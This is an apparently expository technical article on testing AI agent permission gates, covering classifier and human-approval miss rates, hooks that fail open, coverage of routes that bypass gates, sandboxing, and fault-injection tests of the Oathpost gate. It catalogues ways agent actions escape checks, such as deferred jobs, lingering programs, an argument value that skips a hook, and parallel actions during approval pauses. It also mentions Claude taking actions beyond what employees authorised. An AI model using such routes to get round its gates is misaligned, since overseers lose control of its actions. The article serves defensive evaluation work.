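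### Toolkits without a check on values

Many companies build their own agents from a toolkit, and those agents start with whatever protection the toolkit provides by default. A 2026 audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit found that by default, none of them had a fail-closed check of the argument values in each call.

Argument values are the details of a call, such as the amount and the order number in a refund. A toolkit may control which tools an agent can use and still leave the amount unchecked. An agent with permission to issue refunds could then request $380 as easily as $38. The problem here is a missing check, which the developer has to add, rather than a broken one.

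The audit's author also proposes a remedy, so he has an interest in the finding. A developer can repeat the main check by giving an agent a dummy refund tool under the toolkit's default settings and seeing whether a call for a $380 refund runs.

### Why a person or a model cannot fail closed

A relay wrongly gives permission only when it or its circuit is faulty, but a person or a language model can give a wrong approval while working normally. That approval arrives on time and in the right format.

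The software around the person or model can still fail closed. Claude Code's auto mode can deny a call when the classifier, the model that judges risk, returns no verdict. Docker Agent refuses a call if a Docker guard requires human approval and nobody is there to give it. These features address the refusal condition. Whether the approvals are right falls under the rules condition, which requires a measured error rate as evidence.

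Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

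Anthropic then measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

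Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both the classifier and a human tester, 110 dangerous commands would still have passed, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous, so a routine human prompt added very little as a second check.

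The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better on code they care about. Anthropic also sells the classifier it compared them with. The decline over a session is still hard to dismiss, because it was measured among the testers alone.

The classifier's own miss rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Sample | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
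| Real actions by Claude that went beyond what Anthropic employees had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | two attack sets | 7% |
| Ambiguous infrastructure tasks in an outside test | 128 scenarios | 81% |

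The first two rows come from an earlier version of auto mode. The last comes from a secondary report, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It does not measure the classifier alone, because many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without running the classifier.

The ambiguity of the tasks probably matters too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among its own cases, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent, which can happen even when every component is working. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

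Anthropic can reduce the misses only by accepting more false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage is tuned to err towards blocking. By itself, it missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in the set of 52 and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This depends on careful review, and Anthropic's own study suggests that people seldom review routine prompts carefully. A separate review of a few important actions may work better than a prompt that appears hundreds of times a day, but the study did not test this.

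### The case for failing open

Makers choose to fail open because a broken hook that refuses everything stops all work. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool whenever the gateway restarts is worse than a brief gap in inspection. According to Vaughan (2026) in *Hook Gotchas*, Codex's behaviour rests on the assumption that the user would prefer a working agent with a broken hook to a stuck agent. The security scanner for Cursor described in cdot65's *Design Decisions* goes further. It lets everything through on every error, including an unreadable configuration file, because its developer regards scanning as "a guardrail, not a gate", which makes clear that the scanner isn't meant to fail closed.

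Failing closed can block legitimate work. In the forum thread *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a Cursor user who had set `failClosed: true` reported in July 2026 that the agent intermittently could not run shell commands. A component inside Cursor had not started, so Cursor could not launch the hook script and blocked the command. Railway engineers would call this a right-side failure, but if it happens often, the developer is likely to remove the hook. People readily avoid interruptions; according to Anthropic's usage figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

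However, the gap can be long. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes a reported case in which eleven pre-tool hooks missed 6,865 invocations in one session. The project's path contained a space, and the registered commands didn't put the path in quotation marks. Claude Code recorded exit code 127 each time and let the calls proceed. In a failure like this, the menu can still list the hook, and the script can still work when the developer runs it by hand.

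The availability argument is also much stronger for some hooks than for others. If a hook that formats code or writes a log crashes, the work can reasonably continue. Microsoft recommends `allow` for such hooks and `block` for those that enforce a security policy, where a crash that fails open "silently removes the guardrail". Docker builds this distinction into its product. For most events, a hook failure only produces a warning by default, but a tool guard that fails refuses the tool call.

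Cursor lets developers choose, through the `failClosed` option, whether to block an action when a hook fails. In the thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user's hook tried to block a `git push` but returned invalid JSON, and Cursor ran the command. Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks. In September 2026, `failClosed` was still off by default.

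A project can also catch many broken hooks before they interrupt anybody by having its automated build run every hook and fail if one is broken. A mistyped path then stops one build instead of every developer's agent. The build must use the full command from the settings file and the real project path, because running the script directly would have missed the unquoted space. It should also test each policy hook with one call it should refuse and one it should allow, since a hook that refuses everything is broken too.

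The build cannot catch a later outage of the checking service, so a policy hook still needs its fail-closed setting, and someone has to restore the service quickly. Cisco tells customers who turn on both of DefenseClaw's strict settings to set up monitoring that pages someone as soon as the service goes down.

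## guardscope: measuring which actions a gate ever sees

A fail-closed setting affects only the calls that reach the gate, so it cannot extend the gate's coverage. A record of correct verdicts does not establish coverage either. The shop's gate may have decided 10,000 refund requests correctly while a forgotten script used the same payment key to pay refunds without going through the gate.

*Metis* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, concludes that a gate must report which paths it covers, since different tools can produce the same effect but pass through different checks. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) describes a way to test such a report. Its software performs a known set of actions through an agent system and compares the gate's decisions with what the operating-system kernel recorded. The kernel is the core program that other programs must use to open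 a file, start a program or use the network.

### Fifteen kinds of path and eight placements

A path here is the route by which an agent's decision takes effect. Toyoda and colleagues compiled 15 types of path from real harnesses, using two AI models to propose and review candidates, and grouped them into nine families. The table lists questions for an auditor, based on these families. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to agents.

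| Family | Types | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | 2 | Which tools run inside the agent's own program, and do they touch files or the network? |
| Started programs | 2 | Which programs can the agent start, and can they outlive the call? |
| Network connections | 2 | Can the agent's code reach outside addresses, or local services that act for it? |
| Remote tool servers | 1 | Does every call pass through the gate? |
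| Local tool servers | 2 | What checks calls that stay on the same machine? |
| Nested calls | 1 | Does an approved tool call other tools? |
| Delegation | 1 | Do sub-agents inherit the checks? |
| Deferred work | 1 | Can the agent hand a job to a scheduler that runs it later? |
| Outside tool calls | 3 | Can anything other than a tool call make the harness act? |

Like UIC's list of relay faults, this one can contain only what its compilers thought of.

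They then worked out what would happen on each type of path under eight placements of a control, ranging from no control to one in the kernel. An action is checked if its path crosses an enforcement point, prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and bypassed if neither happens. In the counts below, which come from their analysis, a gateway is a checkpoint on the traffic between the harness and its tool servers.

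| Placement of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through it | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
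| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gate's placement determines which actions it sees. Five types of action bypass every gate above the kernel: operations that the harness performs directly, requests to local services that act for the agent, deferred jobs, programs that keep running after the call that started them ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Combining gates above the kernel therefore cannot catch these actions. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that a combination provides more information, such as the request's full text, but does not cover more actions.

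That conclusion holds for those five types but is too strong as a general rule. In the paper's own analysis, harness checks alone miss nine types, including direct network connections, which blocking network access would stop. The row for harness checks plus a gateway also lists as bypassed two types that a gateway alone can catch in some set-ups.

The kernel placement completely misses only one type of tool, the type whose effect stays in the program's memory and so changes nothing outside it. However, kernel records lack detail. They can show that a program connected to the payment provider, but not whether it requested $38 or $380, so the shop still needs a gate that can read the amount.

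guardscope also predicts a product's coverage from its source code. For each type of path, the analysis lists what the product would have to intercept, looks for code that does so, and records a verdict of checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, with the files that support it. Most of the products they classified use the placements with narrower coverage. They based most of these classifications on source code or documentation and ran only a few of the products.

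### The refusal probe and the kernel's record

The second stage replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so every run attempts the same actions. A separate sensor, Tracee, records kernel events throughout. No component under test can select or modify Tracee, and every run must include a report that Tracee was healthy.

Before the measurement starts, the test software attempts one action that the loaded policy must deny. The run proceeds only if the enforcement point refuses the action and the refusal appears in the collected log. This confirms that the gate is enforcing at least that rule and that its records are reaching the tester. A program that has started may not yet be doing either. Without this check, actions that got past a gate during start-up would look like permanent gaps in its coverage.

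The probe tests a gate the way the test train tested the Cambrian line after a restart. Anthropic recommends a similar check for Claude Code's sandbox: try to create a file where the sandbox should forbid it. Software that starts without errors may not have loaded the user's settings, even if it rejects invalid ones. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the company's separate sandbox runtime won't start if its settings file is invalid, but if the default file is missing, it starts with built-in restrictions instead of the user's.

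As with hooks, the test also needs actions that the gate should allow. The probe doesn't show that the policy stays loaded, but repeating it at the end of the run would help check this.

guardscope treats the gate's own records as claims. When the gate reports a denial, the software searches the kernel's record for the trace the action would have left, such as an opened file or a connection. The denial counts only if that trace is absent. If the gate logged a refusal but the connection went out anyway, the result is a failed denial. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, also keep decisions and effects apart, and measure effects from saved files and received web requests. They warn that a log can record a block while the effect record shows delivery.

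A missing trace is good evidence that an action did not happen only if the sensor would have recorded it. The run with no control tests this, because nothing should stop any of the 15 actions and each should leave its trace.

Actions that bypass the gate have no decision record to match, so the test sets each action's target in advance and uses it to identify the action. If the sensor fails or is missing, the software can still produce results, but it labels them self-reported and unverified.

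### What the runs found

Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network directly. Toyoda and colleagues used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for the gateway runs. When the gateway was in front of only the remote tool servers, the module decided only the calls to those servers. Blocking other network traffic also prevented the two direct network actions, which the kernel record confirmed. Routing the local tool servers through the gateway as well let the module decide all seven tool calls.

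The harness's own checks decided all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Neither adding a gateway nor using a policy engine inside the agent's process changed those counts. A second harness, tested in only one placement, gave the same counts.

The kernel placement used ActPlane, a research system that enforces agent policies inside the Linux kernel. It allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight. The missed actions were all seven tool calls and one network message that fell into a documented gap.

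A kernel control acts only on events for which it has a hook, so the 13 types in the table are an upper limit. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) promises only that the system checks every event delivered to a configured hook. The problem predates agents. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) lists missing hooks and requests that never reach the security module among the ways a Linux access check can fail.

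The harness checks and ActPlane missed almost opposite sets of actions. If the results add up, the two together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues report no run that combined them.

The single denial is weaker evidence than it looks. ActPlane ran in a mode that, according to Zheng and colleagues, can kill a program after an operation but cannot block the operation beforehand. That stopped the forbidden program in this test, but it could be too late for a refund that a single message completes. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the guardscope team tried, so a routine system update might remove the control. The refusal probe is a quick way to check whether it has.

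Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on a broader set of 114 recorded rule violations. It detected 77% of them, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that check tool calls. The difference came mainly from violations committed through scripts and other indirect routes. The team designed both ActPlane and the benchmark, and included those routes because earlier benchmarks lacked them, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much the systems would differ in everyday work. The direction of the gap is consistent with guardscope's analysis.

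### What a "checked" result leaves open

The workload exercised only four of the 15 path types. The runs tested just one of the five types said to escape every placement above the kernel, namely operations that the harness performs directly. The claim about the other four is based on analysis.

Even the tested type may depend on the harness. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-reading and editing tools as an example of this type, but Anthropic states that permission rules control which paths those tools may use. The runs used a different harness, Pi. An auditor should therefore treat the published table as a list of things to test on the harness the company uses.

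"Checked" means only that the action reached an enforcement point. A $400 refund approved under a mistyped limit would still count as checked. Singh and Srinivasa studied a gate that approved requests by destination, so it let both legitimate reports and secrets through to an approved service. Their independent detector missed three disclosures that later analysis found, so the detector needs positive controls as much as the gate does.

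Coverage can also fail because of timing, which guardscope's categories do not describe. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work, so an action in a parallel branch could take effect while the person was still deciding, too early for a rejection to prevent it. When language models drove unmodified frameworks, a parallel action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

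### Keeping the agent on signalled track

A train can go only where there are rails, and in normal operation it moves only along routes that the interlocking has checked. These limits give railways much of their coverage before anybody tests a signal. The exceptions are few enough to list, but they still cause accidents.

In June 2025, a broken-down train near Bletchley had to travel the wrong way along a line with no signalled route in that direction. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction, near Bletchley, Buckinghamshire* (2026) found that the signalling system therefore provided no controls or checks for the movement. Signalling staff set up and checked the path themselves but missed that it was invalid. The train derailed at 15 mph, and nobody was hurt.

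The signalling can also fail to detect objects on a line it covers. At some locations the equipment counts the axles of passing trains and does not detect hand trolleys. Staff are supposed to record trolleys on a form instead. *Collision between a passenger train and rail handling trolleys at Queens Park* (2026) describes a night when the team leaders had no copies of the form. A train at 77 mph hit two trolleys that a team had left on the track.

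By default, an agent's program can use any file, address or other program that the operating system permits. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that complete mediation requires the agent to have no way to act except through the gate, and that isolation provides this. Sandboxes and forced network routing try to supply that isolation by removing every other route.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which Claude Code's commands, and any programs they start, can reach the internet only through a proxy, which relays their traffic. Nvidia's OpenShell has a similar design. According to *Airlock* (2026), an outer fence blocks every network path from the agent's sandbox except the channel to a supervisor, which checks outgoing traffic against the policy.

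The network itself has to block traffic that bypasses the proxy, because telling programs to use a proxy is not enough. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, warns that "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment", because the model can see the settings and remove them.

Khan shows how restricting connections in the kernel changes the effect of a developer's mistake. If a developer must put a wrapper, code that asks the gate for permission, around every tool and forgets one, that tool acts without a check. With wrappers alone, the system therefore fails open. If the kernel allows connections only to the gate, the tool's first outside connection fails with an error, and the developer finds the mistake. Khan ran five frameworks under this restriction. The kernel refused the unwrapped tool's connection, while the gate continued to enforce its rules on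 the wrapped tools.

Forced network routing does not cover shared files, shared memory or messages between programs on one machine. In Khan's test, an unwrapped tool could use all three when there were no further restrictions, but could use none of them when a strict filter was applied to its requests to the kernel. If a tool needs to write some files, a second kernel feature can limit its writes to one folder. Before testing that feature, Khan grants no write access and confirms that a write fails, which prevents a false pass on a kernel that does not enforce the restriction.

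A sandbox's boundary also needs checking. Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude Code's file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it. Anthropic says this sandbox is not sufficient by itself for fully unattended work, for which it recommends isolation that encloses the whole Claude Code process.

Isolation can make harmless tasks fail. In Singh and Srinivasa's two main experiments, the agent caused no observed harm in a restrictive sandbox with no approved way out, but it completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one experiment and 12 of 24 in the other. Opening an approved route restored the legitimate uploads but also let some secrets out, so the gate on that route has to check the content as well as the destination.

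For refunds, the shop can also control the payment key. OpenShell's supervisor adds credentials to requests itself, and the shop's enforcement point could do the same, so the agent would never hold the key. The payment provider would then reject refund requests sent by any other route, even one nobody had listed, because those requests would lack a valid login. The auditor would still have to look for other copies of the key, such as the one in the forgotten script.

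## Oathpost: injecting faults into a gate and testing its tests

A gate that sees every refund can still wrongly approve one when its database crashes, so the refusal condition needs separate evidence. Animesh Shaw built a permission gate called Oathpost and has published two sets of tests on it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) broke the gate's components one at a time while requests were arriving. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) applied one policy at four kinds of enforcement point, then altered the gate's code to see whether the tests would detect the changes. Both papers assume that every call reaches the gate.

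### A record before every answer

Oathpost's decision point depends on three other services. The database PostgreSQL stores the records, Redis keeps running counts (such as an agent's recent calls) in memory, and Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a policy engine. For each call, the decision point works through these steps:

1. Check that OPA holds the same version of the policy.
2. Read the counts from Redis and the list of tools from PostgreSQL.
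3. Evaluate the policy twice, in OPA and in a separate engine written in Python.
4. Check budgets, human approvals and emergency stops.
5. Write the decision to the database and wait until it is safely on disk.
6. Send the answer.

If a step fails or the two engines disagree about any rule, the decision point normally returns error code 503 instead of a decision. It constructs an approval only after the record exists, so a crash before step 5 cannot leave an approval behind.

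The enforcement point is a code library wrapped around each tool. It waits two seconds for a decision. If none arrives, it follows the fail mode of the agent's role. Under `closed`, it refuses the call. Under `open_with_alert`, the shipped default, it runs the call and saves a note that no decision arrived. A shop that installed Oathpost, wrote its $50 limit and changed nothing else would therefore pay a $380 refund whenever the decision point was down.

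A role can also run in "observe" mode, in which the gate records what the policy would have decided but lets every call proceed. The fail-closed results below apply only to roles that enforce the policy and that an operator has set to `closed`.

### Thirteen faults and an outside witness

In each test run, a client sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Half were permitted calls by an enforcing role set to `closed`. The rest were forbidden calls by an observing role, which the gate should record as violations and let through. In most runs the fault began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. Shaw ran each of 13 faults five times and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

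Shaw needed an oracle, an independent rule or record that determines whether a test result is correct. The client gave each request a unique number and kept its own list of the answers it received. After each run, Shaw killed the decision point so that it could not write anything more, then ran a program to compare the client's list with the database. The program looked for answers with no record, requests with two records, and records that matched no request.

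| Fault | Decisions | Refused with a 503 | No answer | Decisions after the 2-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database stopped, killed or frozen | 25,218 | 8,163 | 36 | 595 |
| Network to the database cut (two variants) | 17,047 | 5,143 | 88 | 371 |
| Database slowed (two variants) | 17,137 | 4,829 | 312 | 567 |
| Storage for records full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 |
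| Decision point killed three times per run | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 833 |
| OPA killed or frozen | 16,716 | 5,562 | 0 | 0 |
| Redis killed or frozen | 18,997 | 3,281 | 0 | 2,182 |
| **Total** | **125,112** | **29,166** | **1,668** | **4,548** |

The program found no violations. All 125,112 decisions that reached the client had exactly one matching record. Because Shaw wrote both the gate and the program that checked it, an outside replication would strengthen the evidence considerably. Nobody can repeat the experiment until Shaw releases Oathpost's source code, but others can recheck the counts from the published data.

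OPA's restart is the closest parallel to the Cambrian failure, because OPA comes back with no policy loaded. The decision point refused requests while OPA was down, and decisions resumed about a second after OPA restarted. Shaw attributes the recovery to the version check in step 1, which reinstalls the policy when OPA's copy is missing. That explanation comes from reading the code, since the experiment did not record the reinstallation.

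As an exception to the rule about refusing, the decision point refuses calls during a Redis outage only for enforcing roles set to `closed`. For any other role, it treats the missing counts as zero, still decides the call, and records the affected rules as not evaluated. If the shop left its refund role on the default fail mode, a limit of three refunds a minute would not be enforced during the outage, even though the decision point was still answering.

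Because of the faults, the database also recorded decisions that the client never received in time. It held decisions for 287 requests that got no answer and for one that got a 503. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the library would have stopped waiting. An auditor therefore cannot treat a recorded approval as evidence that the refund went out.

### The seven decisions that vanished

A program that finds no missing records may be unable to detect them. As a positive control, Shaw changed one database setting so that PostgreSQL reported each record as saved slightly before it reached the disk, then killed the database in five more runs. The program found seven decisions that the client had received but the database had lost, at least one in each run.

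Oathpost's own check of its records found nothing wrong. Each record carries a fingerprint, a number computed from its contents and from the fingerprint before it:

```
fingerprint(n) = hash( fingerprint(n − 1) followed by record n )
```

Engineers call this a hash chain. If somebody alters record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But if a chain of 100 records loses the last three, the remaining 97 still match. The crash had removed the newest records, so all five chains passed. Detecting the loss required a list kept outside the system, just as the shop's auditor needs the payment provider's ledger as well as the gate's log.

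With the normal setting, the same crash lost nothing in five runs. If the setting made no difference, the five runs with losses would all fall under the other setting by chance only once in 252 times. The control shows that waiting for the disk matters and that the program can detect a missing record. Shaw did not run similar controls for duplicate records, records without a request or damaged chains, so the zeros for those are less certain.

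### From an answer to an action

The database comparison shows what the decision point answered, but a refund depends on what the enforcement point does next. Shaw therefore ran a dummy tool through the real library and logged every time the tool executed. These runs covered 17,810 calls, with three types of fault and a set of runs without one. Roughly half the calls came from the fail-closed role:

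| Fault | Calls by the fail-closed role | Ran with a recorded approval | Ran without one | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 2,183 | 1,984 | 0 | 199 |
| Decision point killed | 1,857 | 1,797 | 0 | 60 |
| Redis killed | 2,123 | 2,018 | 0 | 105 |

The 364 refusals are the direct evidence that the gate failed closed, because all of those calls would have run on a healthy system. The observing role fails open instead. During the same faults, 103 of its calls ran without a decision, and the library recorded a note for each. Another 65 ran after the library timed out waiting for a slow decision point. The decision point then recorded a decision anyway, so those calls appear in the evidence twice.

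The most important gap is that the fail-closed role sent only calls that the policy allows, the equivalent of $38 refunds, so no run tested whether a fault could turn an enforced refusal into an approval. If a crash had made the decision point approve a forbidden call and record the approval, Shaw's checks would have passed it, because they compare answers with records and not with the policy. The ten-line refund gate fails in this way when its list of results comes back empty. Sending a $380 request during each fault, and another just after each recovery, would have covered this case.

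Shaw also tested only one fault at a time, and killed the database process without cutting the power to the machine.

### When the action may already have happened

A gate can refuse a call before it starts but cannot undo one that was interrupted halfway. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected ten classes of fault into a different agent system. The oracle was a test target that recorded every action that reached it. Xu compared several configurations in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

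When the agent's authorisation was invalid or out of date, the fail-open configuration let the action through in all 100 trials. Three fail-closed configurations, including a very simple one, let none through. These trials reused only six constructed cases, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests.

Crashes and repeated requests caused a different problem, duplicate actions. If a payment provider pays a $38 refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and the customer may receive $76, even though the gate approved a permitted refund each time. Xu's simpler configurations repeated an action in 117 of 200 such trials. The full configuration repeated none, because each action had a permanent identifier and the target ignored repeats, a property called idempotency.

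When Xu switched off the step that queries the target about unfinished actions, idempotency still kept actions from running twice, but in 100 of 100 crashes the system could not determine whether the action had taken place. Failures in saving evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because Xu's system saves evidence after sending an action and does not mark the action complete without it. Oathpost records its decision first, so the decision is not left uncertain, but it still cannot determine whether an approved refund went through. The shop has to check that with the payment provider.

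Xu's study also shows how easily a fault test can miscount. In 500 trials on each platform, Xu could not confirm that the intended loss or delay of a response had occurred, so Xu marked those trials unknown and ran a new set with receipts from the fault injector. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem from 1,191 runs in which agents received false tool results. To claim that an agent ignored contrary evidence, a tester must show that the evidence arrived before the agent acted. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false result and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence arrived before the agent acted in only 17 of them. Likewise, a refusal counts as evidence of failing closed only if the tester can show that the fault was in effect when the call arrived.

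### What refusing costs

During most of Oathpost's faults, the gate refused nearly everything. Service usually returned within a second of the repair, and within five seconds at worst. These are right-side failures, and a shop could probably tolerate a short pause in refunds more easily than a wrong payment.

The runtime overhead comes mainly from saving the record, which at low load took about 45% of the time the server spent on a decision. Each customer organisation has one chain, and each new record must wait for the previous one because it needs that record's fingerprint. On Shaw's laptop, a record occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which limits one customer to about 77 records a second. With the whole system running, one customer could get about 58 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Across the five repetitions, this rate ranged from 19 to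 64 decisions a second.

Even 58 decisions a second is about five million a day, far more than the shop needs for refunds. But the rate falls steeply if the database is far away, because saving a record takes four exchanges with the database while the chain is locked. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange, the lock alone would have limited the gate to 2.5 decisions a second, and the gate delivered about one. These measurements come from a single laptop in ordinary use, so the explanation of the bottleneck probably applies to other machines better than the figures do.

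In Xu's measurements, keeping evidence slowed the gate far more than refusing did. The simplest fail-closed configuration ran as fast as the fail-open one, so speed is a poor reason to fail open. The full configuration, with lasting records and recovery, ran about a seventh as fast.

### How much can a clean result show?

Suppose a gate fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a tester sets this chance at 5%:

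```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × p    ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
p        ≈ 3 / n
```

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For Oathpost's 125,112 decisions, the bound is 2.4 in 100,000.

Shaw calculates this figure and then rejects it, because the decisions were not independent trials and most of them had no real chance of failing. In the positive control, the client had received all seven lost decisions between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. At 30 requests a second, only about two requests per run fall in a window that short. The other 2,200 or so provide very little evidence about crashes.

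Shaw prefers to count each fault as one trial. Each type of fault occurred five times, except killing the decision point, which occurred 15 times. The exact equation is better than the approximation for such small numbers. Five clean trials rule out only a failure probability above 45%, and 15 rule out only one above 18%. If a database crash lost a record one time in ten, a test with five crashes would miss the problem 59% of the time.

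The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. If failures arrive at a constant rate, you need about 3/r hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r per hour.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | About one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 months | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 in a million | 114 years | 3 million | 340 |
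| 1 in 100 million | 11,400 years | 300 million | 34,000 |

The last row is the least demanding rate in the SIL 4 band. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that measuring such a rate takes more than 100 million hours of testing. Even a thousand copies running at once would need 34 years to reach 300 million hours.

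Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what the tester believed beforehand. For a tester who starts with no knowledge of the program, they derived a simple formula:

```
chance of t more hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

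After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance that it will run for a year is about 10%. A tester can justify much more confidence only by starting with strong evidence from elsewhere, and Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development process or a record of similar products seldom supplies enough. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so the program has to run for a long time again before anyone can trust it.

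The shop can set a more modest target. Its gate has to fail closed only during an outage, so the target should limit the chance of a wrong payment per outage. If the shop expects ten outages a year and will accept one wrong payment in ten years, the gate may fail in at most one outage in 100. By the rule of three, 300 injected faults without a wrong payment would support a failure rate below that limit. At 75 seconds each, they would take just over six hours.

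Butler and Finelli allow for this kind of case. They calculated that testers could measure even extremely low failure rates in a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. For the gate, the 300 faults would have to resemble real outages and vary in type and timing, because repeating the same crash 300 times reveals little about how the gate behaves when a disk is full. This method also can't cover a fault that nobody thought to inject.

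### One policy at four enforcement points

The fault experiment used only one of the four routes into Oathpost. The routes are a library inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of tool servers, a proxy on the network, and a pre-tool hook for coding agents. All four use the same decision point, so a policy should have the same effect whichever route a call takes.

Shaw tested this with the 186 cases in Oathpost's own test suite and 1,360 generated ones. The generated cases contained unusual numbers, text, addresses and file paths. They had no expected answers, so Shaw checked only that the four routes and the two policy engines agreed. Of all the cases, 1,540 could go through the decision point. The table compares each of the other routes with the library.

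| Route | Same result | Different result | Route could not carry the case | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 |
| Pre-tool hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 |

The five cases in the last column revealed a defect. For some unusual but valid argument values, the hook never consulted the decision point. It first measured the size of the input, and its measuring code could not process those values. The hook treated this error as if the input were too large and the decision point would refuse it too. But the decision point could process the values, and on the other three routes it refused the calls as the policy required.

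If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. If it was set to fail open, the hook gave no verdict, which left the call to the coding agent's own permission checks. An agent could therefore avoid the policy through its choice of argument. Shaw confirmed this by running the hook alone against a stand-in decision point that would have refused every call. The test did not include a real coding agent, so it does not show whether such a call would have run.

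The failure was in a few lines of code that ran before the decision point was queried. The policy and the decision point were both correct, and every fault test on the decision point would have passed. Oathpost's original test cases missed the failure because none of them contained such a value.

The larger numbers in the table come from cases that the gateway and the hook could not carry, mostly because of how Shaw's tests drove them. A better test setup could include most of these cases. But a live system can have the same limitation. If a call reaches the decision point without a network destination, a rule that allows only certain destinations does not apply, and the call goes through. A company that writes such a rule and installs only the gateway, without configuring destinations for each tool, has no control over destinations. This is a reason to test every important rule through every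 route the company uses.

### Damaging the gate to test the tests

A test suite that reports no errors may be missing them, so Shaw first made the gateway, proxy and hook misbehave in ten ways, such as forwarding a refused call or dropping its arguments. The suite detected all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference. These faults came from the suite's own catalogue, so the perfect score mainly shows that the suite catches the faults its author designed it to catch.

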